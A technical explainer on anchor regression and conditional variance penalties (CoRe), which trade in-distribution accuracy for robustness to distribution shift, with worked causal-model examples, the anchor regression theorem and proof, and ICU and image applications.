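# Conditional variance penalties and anchor regression: trading accuracy on familiar data for stability under distribution shift

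## Predicting in conditions that differ from the training data

Anchor regression and conditional variance regularisation (CoRe) are methods for fitting a model that still predicts well when the data change. Ordinary fitting chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Anchor regression and CoRe add a penalty to that average. In anchor regression, the penalty discourages reliance on relationships that vary between groups of data gathered under different conditions, such as different hospitals. In CoRe, it discourages reliance on features that vary between pictures of the same object. Both methods lead to higher error on data that resemble the training data, and most of the debate concerns whether the protection justifies this increase.

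In intensive care, clinicians give vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients. Vasopressor use is therefore associated with death, as Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Within one hospital this association is useful for prediction, because the prescription reflects how sick the clinician thought the patient was. But if a second hospital prescribes the same drugs more freely, many of its patients on vasopressors are only moderately ill, and a model trained at the first hospital overestimates their risk. The drug raises blood pressure in both hospitals, but its association with death depended on the first hospital's treatment policy.

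The loss of accuracy in a move like this varies a lot. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis, found that performance tends to fall in outside data, though by less than earlier studies had suggested. Its main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who will have the event above a random patient who will not (0.5 is chance). A small drop in AUROC can accompany a serious failure. In a 2019 sepsis competition, the AUROC dropped only mildly in a new hospital, but the models did worse than making no predictions at all on a score that rewarded timely warnings. Models can also improve in a new setting. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, lists one model with an AUROC of 0.720 on internal data, 0.577 in one outside group of patients and 0.798 in another. The average error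 on the training data is not enough to predict whether a model will improve or get worse.

### Environments, shifts and errors

An environment is a group of data collected under one set of conditions, such as in one hospital, on one day, or in one laboratory batch. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries and economic data divided into consecutive blocks of time. The training data cover a few environments, but the model may later be used in many others for which there are no data, such as the remaining countries or all future economic conditions.

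A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is later used on. Londschien and colleagues list several ordinary causes of shift between the hospital databases they use. Hospitals record vital signs with different software, and they differ in how readily they prescribe a drug or order a blood test. They also admit different patients. One of the databases comes from a children's hospital, and another covers only patients with a suspected infection. Some hospitals barely record blood pressure.

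In-distribution error is the expected error on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Analysts usually estimate it by setting aside a random part of their data and testing on it, so the estimate contains no information about distribution shift. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) describes a demonstration by the statistician Brad Efron, who trained a model on the first part of a dataset and tested it on the last part. The error rate differed widely from the average over many random splits of the same data, apparently because the late observations followed a different distribution.

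Most of the theory concerns linear models. A linear model predicts an outcome Y, such as a patient's blood lactate level, as a weighted sum Xb of measured predictors X, with coefficients b. The residual is the outcome minus the prediction, so if the lactate level is 3.0 and the model predicts 2.2, the residual is 0.8. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the b that minimises the average squared residual over the pooled training data, ignoring which environment each patient came from.

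OLS uses any association, including one created by a hidden confounder, which is an unmeasured variable that influences both the predictors and the outcome. In the vasopressor case, severity of illness is a hidden confounder to the extent that the records don't capture it.

### A model small enough to work by hand

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, saying how each variable arises from its causes and noise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, use a very small one:

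- H = noise
- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

The three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A equals +1 or −1 with equal probability and can be thought of as a label for two environments. H is a hidden confounder because it affects both X and Y and the analyst does not observe it.

Under the equation for Y, raising X by one unit by outside intervention raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. OLS gives 5/3, or about 1.67, because a high X usually comes with a high H, which also raises Y directly. Bühlmann and Ćevid give the general formula for this excess, Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, H) δ, where δ is the direct effect of H on Y. Here X has variance 3, its covariance with H is 1 and δ is 2, so the excess is 2/3.

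1.67 is the right value for prediction on familiar data, but it doesn't correctly predict what happens when something moves X. A shift intervention is an outside change that adds a fixed or random amount to a variable and then spreads through the equations. For example, if a hospital raises every patient's dose of a drug by 10 milligrams, blood pressure also changes because it depends on the dose. In the small model, replacing A with a fixed number t shifts X by t on average. Y changes with X, while H stays the same.

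Instrumental-variable regression (IV) is an old technique for estimating the causal coefficient when a confounder is hidden. It uses only the variation in the predictors caused by an outside variable. In the small model, this means comparing the two environments. X and Y both average +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so the difference in Y divided by the difference in X is 1. H does not affect the comparison because its average is the same in both environments.

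The textbook application concerns schooling and pay. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), which Fredriksson, Mörk and Svensson edited for the Nobel Prize in economics, explains how Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger did it. American children born early in the year may leave school sooner than children born late in the year, and chance decides the birthday. Comparing people born in the first and last quarters, Angrist and Krueger estimated that an extra year of school raises earnings by 9%. The plain association was 7%. (Oddly, this is the reverse of what one would expect if talent were the hidden confounder, since talented people both stay in school and earn well.)

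IV relies on the strong assumption that the outside variable affects the outcome only through the predictors. This is plausible for a birthday but almost certainly false for a hospital label, because hospitals differ in how sick their patients are and how well they treat them, as well as in what they measure. Anchor regression drops this assumption. An anchor is a variable from outside the system, such as an environment label, that produces the differences seen in training, and it may act on the predictors, the outcome or the hidden confounder. Without the assumption, the analyst is no longer guaranteed to find the causal coefficient.

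### The worst case and its two extremes

All of this fits into one optimisation problem. Let 𝓕 be a set of distributions that the model might meet, and write E_F for the expected value under a distribution F in that set. The problem is

min over b of max over F in 𝓕 of E_F[(Y − Xb)²].

The worst-case risk of coefficients b is their largest error under any distribution in 𝓕. The goal is to find the b with the smallest worst-case risk.

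The solution depends on which distributions 𝓕 contains. If 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, there is nothing to maximise over, and the solution is OLS. If it contains distributions produced by arbitrarily strong interventions on X, the solution is the vector of causal coefficients. In the small model, for example, the residual is (1 − b)X + 2H + noise. Interventions can make X arbitrarily large, so the worst-case error is finite only when b = 1.

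That protection costs accuracy on the training distribution. The equations give the following expected squared errors for the OLS coefficient, the causal coefficient and one in between:

| Coefficient b | Training distribution | Shift t = 1.8 | Shift t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (OLS) | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 1.38 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 7.38 |
| 1 (causal) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has an error 36% above that of OLS on familiar data, and it matches OLS only when the shift reaches 2, twice the size of the shifts seen in training. At a shift of 1.8, the coefficient 1.38 has a lower error than both, and on the training distribution its error is only about 7% above that of OLS. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue for such intermediate coefficients because real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large, so insisting on full protection usually sacrifices more accuracy than necessary.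 Even the causal coefficient does not protect against every kind of shift, since its error also grows without limit if the shift affects H instead of X.

A middle ground requires choosing which moderate shifts to include in 𝓕. One popular choice is a ball, meaning all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ball fixes the size of a shift but ignores how shifts arise. A ball large enough to include the shifts that matter may also include many that could never happen, and a smaller ball may leave out the ones that matter. A causal model can instead define 𝓕 by stating which equations can change and which stay fixed. Anchor regression learns the plausible directions of change from the differences between training environments, and a number γ (gamma) sets how far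 beyond those differences the protection extends. At γ = 1 the method is OLS, and larger values protect against larger shifts. For linear models, a theorem gives the exact correspondence between γ and the shifts it protects against.

Images need a different 𝓕. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, cite research on predicting a person's gender from a picture of the iris. Earlier systems had looked accurate, but their accuracy dropped on pictures of people without cosmetics. They had largely been detecting mascara, which thickens the eyelashes, and some lashes remain in the picture after software cuts out the iris. Looking for the causes of Y does not help here, because the pixels do not cause the person's gender. Protecting against arbitrary changes to every pixel would leave nothing to predict from. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen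 therefore include in 𝓕 only changes in what they call style, such as brightness, image quality, posture or make-up. The strength of the CoRe penalty is λ (lambda), and λ = 0 is ordinary pooled training. They prove links between the penalty and style shifts under their own conditions.

### Three different variances

People describe several methods in this field as penalising "variance across environments", and the phrase covers at least three different quantities.

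- CoRe penalises variation in the predictions (or losses) among examples of the same object and class, for instance among several photographs of one person wearing glasses.
- Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalises the variance of the average loss across environments, so that an error of 3 in one hospital and 5 in another counts against the model.
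- Anchor regression penalises the spread of the mean residuals across environments, where a mean residual is the average of outcome minus prediction within one environment.

The last two are easy to confuse, but they behave differently in the small model. With the OLS coefficient, the mean residual is −0.67 in the environment where A = +1 and +0.67 where A = −1, so predictions are too high in the first and too low in the second. The anchor penalty therefore pushes b towards 1. The average squared error, however, is 3.67 in both environments, and it is also equal across them at every other value of b. The V-REx penalty is therefore always zero, and V-REx returns plain OLS.

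Londschien (2026) explains this in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* by splitting the average squared error in an environment into the square of its mean residual plus the variance of its residuals. Squaring removes the sign of the mean residual, so V-REx misses the difference above. The variance term can also make V-REx penalise a model whose mean residuals are the same in every environment. Suppose a model's mean residual is zero in two hospitals, but one of them has noisier laboratory equipment. The average losses differ, so V-REx penalises the model, but the anchor penalty is zero.

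CoRe cannot be computed on the small model because no object appears in it twice. It needs no environment labels, since Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat the environment as unobserved. It instead needs an identifier, such as the name of the person in the photograph, for at least a small fraction of the images. In practice, the choice between CoRe and the other two methods often depends on which kind of label a dataset has.

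### Where the methods came from

Bühlmann traces the underlying idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognized in 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) infers causes from this stability. Its method, invariant causal prediction, tests which sets of predictors have the same relation to the outcome in every environment and keeps the predictors common to all the sets that pass. With a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, every predictor it keeps is a direct cause. If the environments differ too little to identify the causes, it may keep none.

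That caution suits a scientist looking for causes better than a forecaster, who has to predict something either way. Both penalties came out of the Seminar for Statistics at ETH Zurich, where Bühlmann and Meinshausen work, within about three years of that paper. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen introduced CoRe in 2017, borrowing the division of an image's features into stable and changeable ones from earlier work by Gong and colleagues. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen were among those who introduced anchor regression in 2018. They did not know that, on a finite sample, it coincides with the k-class estimators, which econometricians had devised in the late 1950s to estimate causal coefficients better than IV does. Martin Emil Jakobsen noticed the connection. Anchor regression's guarantee about prediction under shifts was new.

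## What is proved about anchor regression

The guarantee belongs to an estimator that is easy to define. Any coefficients b leave residuals on the training data, and the anchor predicts part of each residual. OLS gives that part the same weight as the rest. Rothenhäusler and colleagues multiply it by γ and choose the b that minimises

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ · E[(P_A R)²], where R = Y − Xb.

P_A R is the best linear prediction of the residual R from the anchor A. If A is an environment label, this prediction is just the mean residual of the environment, and the criterion becomes

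(average residual variance within environments) + γ × (average squared mean residual),

where each environment counts in proportion to its share of the data.

Suppose two linear models predict blood lactate in two hospitals of equal size. The first has mean residuals of +0.4 and −0.4, with a residual variance of 1.0 in both hospitals. The second has mean residuals of +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 1.2 in both. At γ = 1, their scores are 1.16 and 1.21, so the first model is better because its score is lower. At γ = 5, the scores are 1.80 and 1.25, so the second is better, as it is for any γ above 1.33.

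Fitting the model takes no special software. The analyst subtracts the overall means from X and Y, multiplies each environment's mean by √γ, leaves the differences between patients within an environment unchanged, and runs OLS on the transformed data. With γ = 4, a hospital whose average lactate is 0.3 above the overall mean moves to 0.6 above it, so each of its patients' values rises by 0.3. In matrix form, the analyst multiplies X and Y by Id + (√γ − 1)Π_A, where Id is the identity matrix and Π_A projects onto the columns of A. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial data from a perturbed system. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from this OLS fit are not valid because of possible confounding.

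Anchor regression uses the anchor only to fit b. The prediction for a new patient is Xb, as usual, so it can be computed even for a patient from a new hospital, which has no label in the training data.

### From γ = 0 to infinity

At γ = 0, anchor regression uses only the variation within environments. This regresses out the anchor, which amounts to adding a hospital indicator to the model as an extra predictor, as statisticians often do to correct for differences between groups. But the indicator absorbs any mean residual, however large, and a new hospital has no indicator to absorb it. Bühlmann and Ćevid therefore call adding A as a predictor the opposite of anchor regression with a large γ.

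At γ = 1, the two parts of the criterion add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is OLS. As γ goes to infinity, the mean residuals dominate the criterion and the solution approaches the one given by the IV formula. If several coefficient vectors make every mean residual zero, the limit is the one with the lowest training error. The limit equals the causal coefficient only when the anchor meets the IV assumptions.

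The k-class estimators of econometrics trace the same path from OLS to IV. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, write a k-class estimator with a parameter κ (kappa) between 0 and 1 as the minimiser of

OLS loss + κ/(1 − κ) × IV loss,

where the IV loss is the part of the squared error that the anchor explains. The anchor criterion is the OLS loss plus (γ − 1) times the IV loss. So γ = 1/(1 − κ), and κ = 0.8 is the same estimator as γ = 5.

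With few or weak instruments, the IV estimate can vary enormously from sample to sample, and in some settings its variance is infinite. Econometricians stopped short of IV for this different reason, since moving the estimate towards OLS makes it more stable. They wanted the causal coefficient in the end, so they usually let κ approach 1 as the sample grew. Anchor regression keeps γ finite even with unlimited data, so its coefficients are deliberately not causal. Jakobsen and Peters prove that k-class estimators with a fixed κ have the same kind of worst-case guarantee, whether or not the data identify the causal coefficient.

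The PULSE estimator chooses its penalty γ with a statistical test. It increases the penalty from zero until the test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor. When the instruments are weak, the test seldom rejects, so PULSE stays close to OLS. Under the IV assumptions, it still converges to the causal coefficient. In simulations, it varied less than its competitors and did better overall in several settings, including some with weak instruments. PULSE suits an analyst who wants to estimate the causal effect. Someone who wants predictions under shifts of limited size has no particular reason to use this γ, because the value at which the test stops rejecting depends on the sample size.

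### The theorem and its proof

Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the training data come from a linear structural causal model. Stack the predictors, the outcome and the hidden variables into one vector Z = (X, Y, H). Then

Z = BZ + ε + MA.

The matrix B contains the effects of the variables on one another, and the shift matrix M contains the direct effects of the anchor on each variable. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the anchor. The model allows feedback loops as long as the equations have exactly one solution. X and Y have mean zero in training, so shifts are measured from the overall training average.

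Under new conditions, a shift v takes the place of MA, while B and the distribution of ε stay as they were. The theorem is that for every b,

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ · E[(P_A R)²] = max over v in C(γ) of E_v[R²],

where C(γ) contains the shifts v with vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M · E[AAᵀ] · Mᵀ. The left side is the anchor criterion, which the analyst can compute from training data. The right side is the worst-case risk over a set of conditions that may never have occurred.

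Here the matrix inequality symbol ⪯ means that (xᵀv)² is at most γ · E[(xᵀMA)²] for every vector x. The proof has four steps.

1. Solving the equations gives Z = (Id − B)⁻¹(ε + MA). The residual Y − Xb is a weighted sum of the entries of Z, so it is also a weighted sum of the noise and the anchor's contribution: R = wᵀ(ε + MA), for some vector w that depends on b and B.
2. Under a shift, R = wᵀε + wᵀv. The noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with v, so the cross term vanishes on squaring: E_v[R²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)².
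3. Putting x = w in the definition of ⪯ gives (wᵀv)² ≤ γ · E[(wᵀMA)²] for every v in C(γ).
4. In the training data wᵀMA is the part of the residual that the anchor predicts, P_A R, and wᵀε is what remains. Substituting both gives the anchor criterion.

One gap remains, since step 3 gives only an upper bound. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take it for granted that some shift in the set reaches the bound, and one does. Write S for γ · M · E[AAᵀ] · Mᵀ and take v = Sw/√(wᵀSw). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts this v inside C(γ), and (wᵀv)² equals wᵀSw, which is the bound. (If wᵀSw is zero, no shift in the set affects the residual and there is nothing to show.)

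The proof does not assume that b minimises anything, so the identity holds for any linear predictor, including one already fitted by OLS. The analyst can compute the predictor's worst-case risk from its residuals in each environment, without knowing B, M or the hidden variables.

### Size and direction of the shifts

The shift v can also be random, in which case the expected value of vvᵀ replaces vvᵀ in the definition of C(γ). The set therefore includes extra noise as well as fixed displacements.

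γ controls the size. Since the condition concerns squares, γ = 5 covers shifts √5 ≈ 2.24 times as large as those in the training data. γ = 1 already covers something, so OLS has a guarantee of its own against shifts of the typical training size.

"Typical" means a root mean square, so a single unusual environment can lie well outside it. With two equal environments, γ = 1 is just large enough to cover both. With ten equal hospitals, one outlying hospital may stay outside the set until γ reaches 9. A hospital that supplies 1% of the patients may stay outside until γ reaches 99, because it contributes little to E[AAᵀ]. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise weighting environments equally when their sizes are very different, because otherwise a few large ones dominate the penalty.

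M determines the directions of the shifts, and γ does not affect them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with two predictors, in which a single anchor raises X₁ by 1 and the hidden confounder H by 2. The set then contains only shifts that move X₁ and H in the ratio 1 to 2, so it excludes a shift of X₁ alone, however large γ is. With a second anchor that moves X₁ alone, the set becomes an ellipse, and it includes any given combination of changes to X₁ and H if γ is large enough.

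Differences among four hospitals span at most three directions, whether the model has five predictors or fifty. More anchors protect against more kinds of change, but if an anchor represents a kind of change that never recurs, protecting against it reduces accuracy without any benefit.

### The small model again

In the model with A = ±1, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, all of this reduces to one line of algebra. Write u = b − 1 for the distance from the causal coefficient. When an outside change sets A to t, the residual is

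−ut + (2 − u)H − u · (noise in X) + (noise in Y),

and its expected square is u²t² + (2 − u)² + u² + 1. In training t² is always 1. The anchor criterion is the same expression with γ in place of t², which is the theorem in miniature. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = 2/(2 + γ), so b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

| γ | Coefficient b | Training error | Error at t = 1.8 | Largest error for shifts up to √5 |
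|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (anchor regressed out) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 |
| 1 (OLS) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.43 |
| ∞ (IV) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last column shows the worst case that γ = 5 minimises. On the training distribution, the error for γ = 5 is 12% higher than that of OLS. With no shift (t = 0), regressing out the anchor gives the lowest error, 3.00, compared with 4.02 for γ = 5.

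γ = 5 has a lower error than OLS once the shift exceeds about 1.48, and a lower error than IV until the shift reaches about 3.46. It therefore stays ahead of IV well past the 2.24 for which it is optimal. In this model, the solution for a given γ beats IV as long as t² is below 2γ + 2. An analyst who underestimates future shifts somewhat still does better than with the causal coefficient. I would not count on the same margin elsewhere, as it depends on the numbers in the equations.

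If the analyst knew the size of the shift exactly, the best choice would be γ = t². For t = 1.8, γ is 3.24 and b is 1.38, the intermediate coefficient from the earlier comparison of OLS with the causal coefficient.

### Anchors that act on the outcome or the confounder

Because the anchor may enter any equation, the coefficients with the best guarantee can be far from the causal ones. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show this with an example in which the shift acts on the hidden confounder. The true causal coefficient had a higher error than both OLS and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift.

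A variant of the small model explains why. Let the anchor act on H instead of X:

- H = A + noise
- X = H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

The causal coefficient of X is still 1. If an outside change moves H by t, the expected squared errors are:

- causal coefficient (b = 1): 5 + 4t²
- OLS (b = 2.33): 3.22 + 0.44t²
- anchor regression with γ = 5 (b = 2.71): 4.02 + 0.08t²
- the limit as γ goes to infinity (b = 3): 5

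When H rises by one unit, X rises by one and Y by three. X therefore serves as a proxy for H, and a coefficient of 3 on X predicts the change in Y exactly. The causal coefficient measures how Y would change if someone intervened on X, which doesn't happen here.

If the anchor adds directly to Y and does not affect the predictors, the mean residuals are the same for every b. The penalty is then constant, so the solution is OLS for every γ. The theorem still holds, but the worst-case risk grows with γ, and no choice of b can prevent this.

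The projectability condition, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues call it, requires that some b make every mean residual zero. It holds when adding Cov(A, Y) as an extra column to Cov(A, X) leaves the rank unchanged, which analysts can test on their data. The condition usually holds when there are more predictors than independent differences between environments. With twenty hospitals and five predictors, it would hold only if the data had a special structure.

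When the condition holds, the residuals from the limiting coefficients have the same distribution under every shift in the directions of M, however strong. A second study with different shifts in those directions would also yield the same limiting coefficients, provided that B and M are the same and the noise differs at most by an overall scale. Bühlmann and Ćevid call these coefficients "diluted causal" because they share the invariance of causal coefficients but do not necessarily measure a causal effect.

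### γ as a percentile

The same criterion can also be derived without a structural causal model. Suppose X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. At a given value of the anchor, the expected squared error is the variance of the residual at that value, which is the same for all anchor values, plus the square of the mean residual at that value. The mean residual is Gaussian across anchor values, so its square is E[(P_A R)²] times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom (the square of a standard normal variable).

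It follows that the α-quantile of the error across anchor values is the anchor criterion, with γ equal to the α-quantile of that chi-squared distribution. A γ of 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the error, and 2.71 minimises the 90th. OLS, with γ = 1, minimises the 68th percentile, and γ = 5 roughly the 97.5th. (The CVaR in the name of Londschien's later variant stands for conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst tail instead of picking out one percentile.)

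Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove a version for environments. It assumes that each hospital's shift, including the next one's, is an independent draw from a single Gaussian distribution. Setting γ = 3.84 then minimises the error level that 95% of new hospitals stay below. This guarantee is more natural than a worst-case one, but it depends on having enough hospitals and on the new one coming from the same population. With only four hospitals, the average squared mean residual is calculated from four numbers, so the 95% figure is unreliable.

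Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against choosing γ from a chi-squared table, because real data are rarely Gaussian. They recommend holding out whole environments in cross-validation and choosing the γ that minimizes a given percentile of the error on them. Bühlmann and Ćevid suggest the γ that minimizes error on the worst held-out environment. Random splits of the pooled data would favour values of γ near 1.

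### When every γ gives the same answer

If the coefficients at γ = 0 and in the limit of infinite γ are the same, then so are all the solutions in between. This is because the criterion is a sum of two convex functions of b, one multiplied by γ, and a point that minimises both functions minimises every such sum. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability.

Under the linear model and the projectability condition, anchor-stable coefficients have the same expected error under every shift in the directions of M, and OLS on the shifted data would return the same coefficients. OLS is then as robust in those directions as any other choice, so there is no need to trade accuracy on familiar data for stability.

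If the system also has no feedback loops, an anchor acts directly on each predictor, and correlations reflect the causal structure, with no effects that cancel exactly, then anchor stability has a causal meaning. It implies that no hidden confounder links the predictors to the outcome, and that the coefficients give the total causal effects. Economists reason similarly when they compare their OLS and IV estimates and are reassured when the two agree. The theorem justifies such a comparison without first assuming that the instrument is valid. In the small model the two ends are 2 and 1, and the difference correctly indicates the confounder.

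Without the assumption that rules out exact cancellation, the solutions can agree for every γ and still not equal the causal coefficient. For example, if the anchor in the original small model also adds directly to the outcome, so that Y = X + 2H + A + noise, regressing out the anchor still gives 2. The IV formula now also gives 2, because Y averages +2 in one environment and −2 in the other, while X averages ±1. The solution is therefore 2 for every γ, but the causal coefficient is still 1. Exact cancellation is improbable, but with limited data, near agreement looks the same as exact agreement. Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose anchor stability mainly for screening large numbers of possible effects, where a false lead does little harm, and they apply a weakened form of it to gene-expression data.

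### More predictors than observations

The theorem is about exact expected values, but an analyst has only a sample, sometimes with more predictors than patients. For such samples, Rothenhäusler and colleagues add a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero. The computation is again standard, a lasso fit on the transformed data.

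They then bound the excess worst-case risk, meaning the amount by which the fitted model's worst-case risk exceeds the smallest achievable one. For environment labels with equal weights, Gaussian noise and predictors that are not too strongly collinear, the excess is at most of the order

s · (log d + log m) / n_min.

Here s is the number of nonzero coefficients in the ideal solution, d the number of predictors, m the number of environments and n_min the number of observations in the smallest environment. The usual bound for the lasso is s · log d / n, where n is the total sample size. Adding predictors therefore weakens the bound only slightly, but having even one small environment can weaken it a lot. Ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each have n = 10,000 and n_min = 1,000, so the bound is roughly ten times weaker than the lasso's, ignoring constants. If one hospital has only 50 patients,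 n_min is 50. The constants also depend on γ.

The bound is useful only if s, the number of nonzero coefficients at the chosen γ, is small. A hidden confounder that affects every predictor can make all the coefficients nonzero, even when Y has only three causes.

### What the theorem assumes

The model is linear, and shifts only add to variables. If the noise is also independent of the anchor, the environments differ only in their means. Every hospital must then have the same variances, correlations and within-hospital regression slopes. Analysts can check this, and real hospitals are unlikely to satisfy it exactly.

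Shifts can easily fail to be additive. In the vasopressor example, the shift is additive if a hospital gives every patient a fixed extra dose. But if its doctors raise the dose more steeply as patients get sicker, they change an entry of B, and the theorem gives no guarantee against that change at any γ. Differences in noise between environments also violate the assumptions, though a later extension handles them. For nonlinear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues define the same criterion and conjecture that it behaves similarly, but they don't describe the shifts it covers as exactly.

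The restriction to directions seen in training is harder to check, because the training data contain no information about the missing directions. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) proves that existing robustness methods are suboptimal when the training data only partly determine the worst-case risk, which happens when new shifts come from unseen directions.

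The theorem also assumes that the analyst observes the anchor itself. This is reasonable for a hospital label but less so for neighbourhood income, which surveys measure with error. According to *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021), using one noisy proxy in place of the anchor gives a guarantee for a strictly smaller set of shifts. How much smaller depends on the noise in the proxy, which the analyst cannot estimate from the data. With two proxies, a modified estimator recovers the full guarantee.

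## What is proved about conditional variance penalties

CoRe suits data with no recorded anchor, such as photographs from many cameras, places and seasons that nobody labelled. Differences between pictures of the same person can't be due to who the person is, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use them to learn which features of an image can change.

### How the class produces the image

Suppose the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The structural causal model starts with the class and ends with the image:

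- Y (glasses or no glasses) = function of D and noise
- ID (which person) = function of Y and noise
- core features = function of Y and ID
- style features = function of Y, ID and noise, plus a shift Δ
- X (the image) = function of the core and style features

D is the unobserved environment. The shape of the frames is a core feature, and brightness is a style feature. People wear sunglasses more often outdoors, where pictures are also brighter, so brightness helps to predict glasses in holiday snapshots but may not in studio portraits. A new environment can change the style features through Δ, but not the core features of a given person in a given class.

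The class causes the image in this model, so the predictors are effects of the outcome. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that this holds if Y is the true object in front of the camera, but if Y is a label that someone gave to an existing picture, the image causes Y. What counts as style also depends on the task, and their example is whether an elephant has to be grey.

The worst-case risk is the largest risk over a set 𝓕 of distributions whose style features have shifted by at most ξ (xi). Shifts are measured by their average square, relative to the variance of the style features among pictures of the same person and class, so a shift of two standard deviations corresponds to ξ = 4. Shifts may depend on the class, so 𝓕 includes distributions in which only the pictures without glasses become brighter.

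### The estimator

CoRe minimises

average loss + λ · Ĉ,

where Ĉ is the average variance of the model's predictions within groups. A group consists of all examples with the same class and the same ID. If there are m groups, and group j contains n_j examples with mean prediction μ_j, then

Ĉ = (1/m) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_{i in j} (f(x_i) − μ_j)².

If a model gives three pictures of one person in glasses the scores 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, the mean is 2.0 and the group contributes a variance of (0.36 + 0 + 0.36)/3 = 0.24. Pictures of the same person without glasses form a separate group, because the model should respond to the glasses.

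An example without an ID forms its own group, which has zero variance. If no object appears twice, the penalty is zero and CoRe is the same as pooled training. Single examples also lower the average. Suppose 200 of 10,000 groups are pairs, the rest are single examples, and the true variance within groups is 0.5. Dividing by n_j makes the average contribution of a pair 0.25, so Ĉ is about 0.005, a hundredth of the true value. The same λ can therefore give a strong penalty in one dataset and a negligible one in another.

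The penalty can use either the variance or the standard deviation, within each group, of either the predictions or the losses, which gives four variants. For classifiers, the prediction is the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The four variants did not differ significantly in a test on photographs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mostly use the variance of the logit, but their theorem about small shifts concerns the standard deviation of the loss.

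### A linear example

For a linear predictor Xb, the penalty is λ · bᵀΣb, where Σ is the average covariance matrix of the predictors within groups. Ordinary ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, λ · bᵀb, which weights every direction equally. CoRe is a ridge penalty that instead weights each direction by how much the predictors vary along it among examples of the same object and class.

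An invented example shows the effect. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

- X₁ = Y + U, where U has variance 1 and stays the same for all examples of an object
- X₂ = Y + S, where S has variance ¼ and changes from one example to the next

U and S have mean zero and are independent of each other and of Y. X₁ plays the part of a core feature and X₂ that of a style feature. With squared error as the loss, CoRe minimises

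(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₁² + b₂²/4 + λ · b₂²/4.

The solution is b₁ = (1 + λ)/(2λ + 6) and b₂ = 2/(λ + 3). The last three columns of the table give the expected squared error when X₂ = Y + S (as in training), X₂ = S, and X₂ = −Y + S.

| λ | b₁ | b₂ | Training distribution | X₂ unrelated to Y | Link between X₂ and Y reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2.39 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
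| ∞ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

OLS gives X₂ four times the weight of X₁ because X₂ is less noisy. Predicting 0 for every example has an error of 1, and after the reversal the error of OLS is more than twice that. With λ = 7, the error is almost double that of OLS on familiar data, but about a third of it after the reversal. If the link only weakens, so that X₂ = aY + S with a below 1, OLS has the lowest error of the three until a falls to about 0.44, and λ = 7 has the lowest from there until a falls to about 0.13.

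OLS would give the same coefficients on data in which S had variance 2 instead of ¼. For any linear predictor and squared error, the CoRe criterion equals the expected error after adding random noise to the predictors, if the noise has covariance λΣ and is unrelated to everything else. This is an exact guarantee of the same kind as the anchor theorem. It does not cover the reversal, because the shift in the reversal depends on the class. For λ = 7, the guaranteed error under added noise is 0.40, while the error after the reversal is 0.81.

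### Why the variance has to be conditional

A penalty on the overall variance of the predictions would need no IDs, but it would mainly discourage the model from separating the classes, which a classifier has to do. In the example, the OLS predictions have a variance of 0.83, of which 0.69 comes from the difference between the classes, 0.03 from differences between objects in the same class, and only 0.11 from style.

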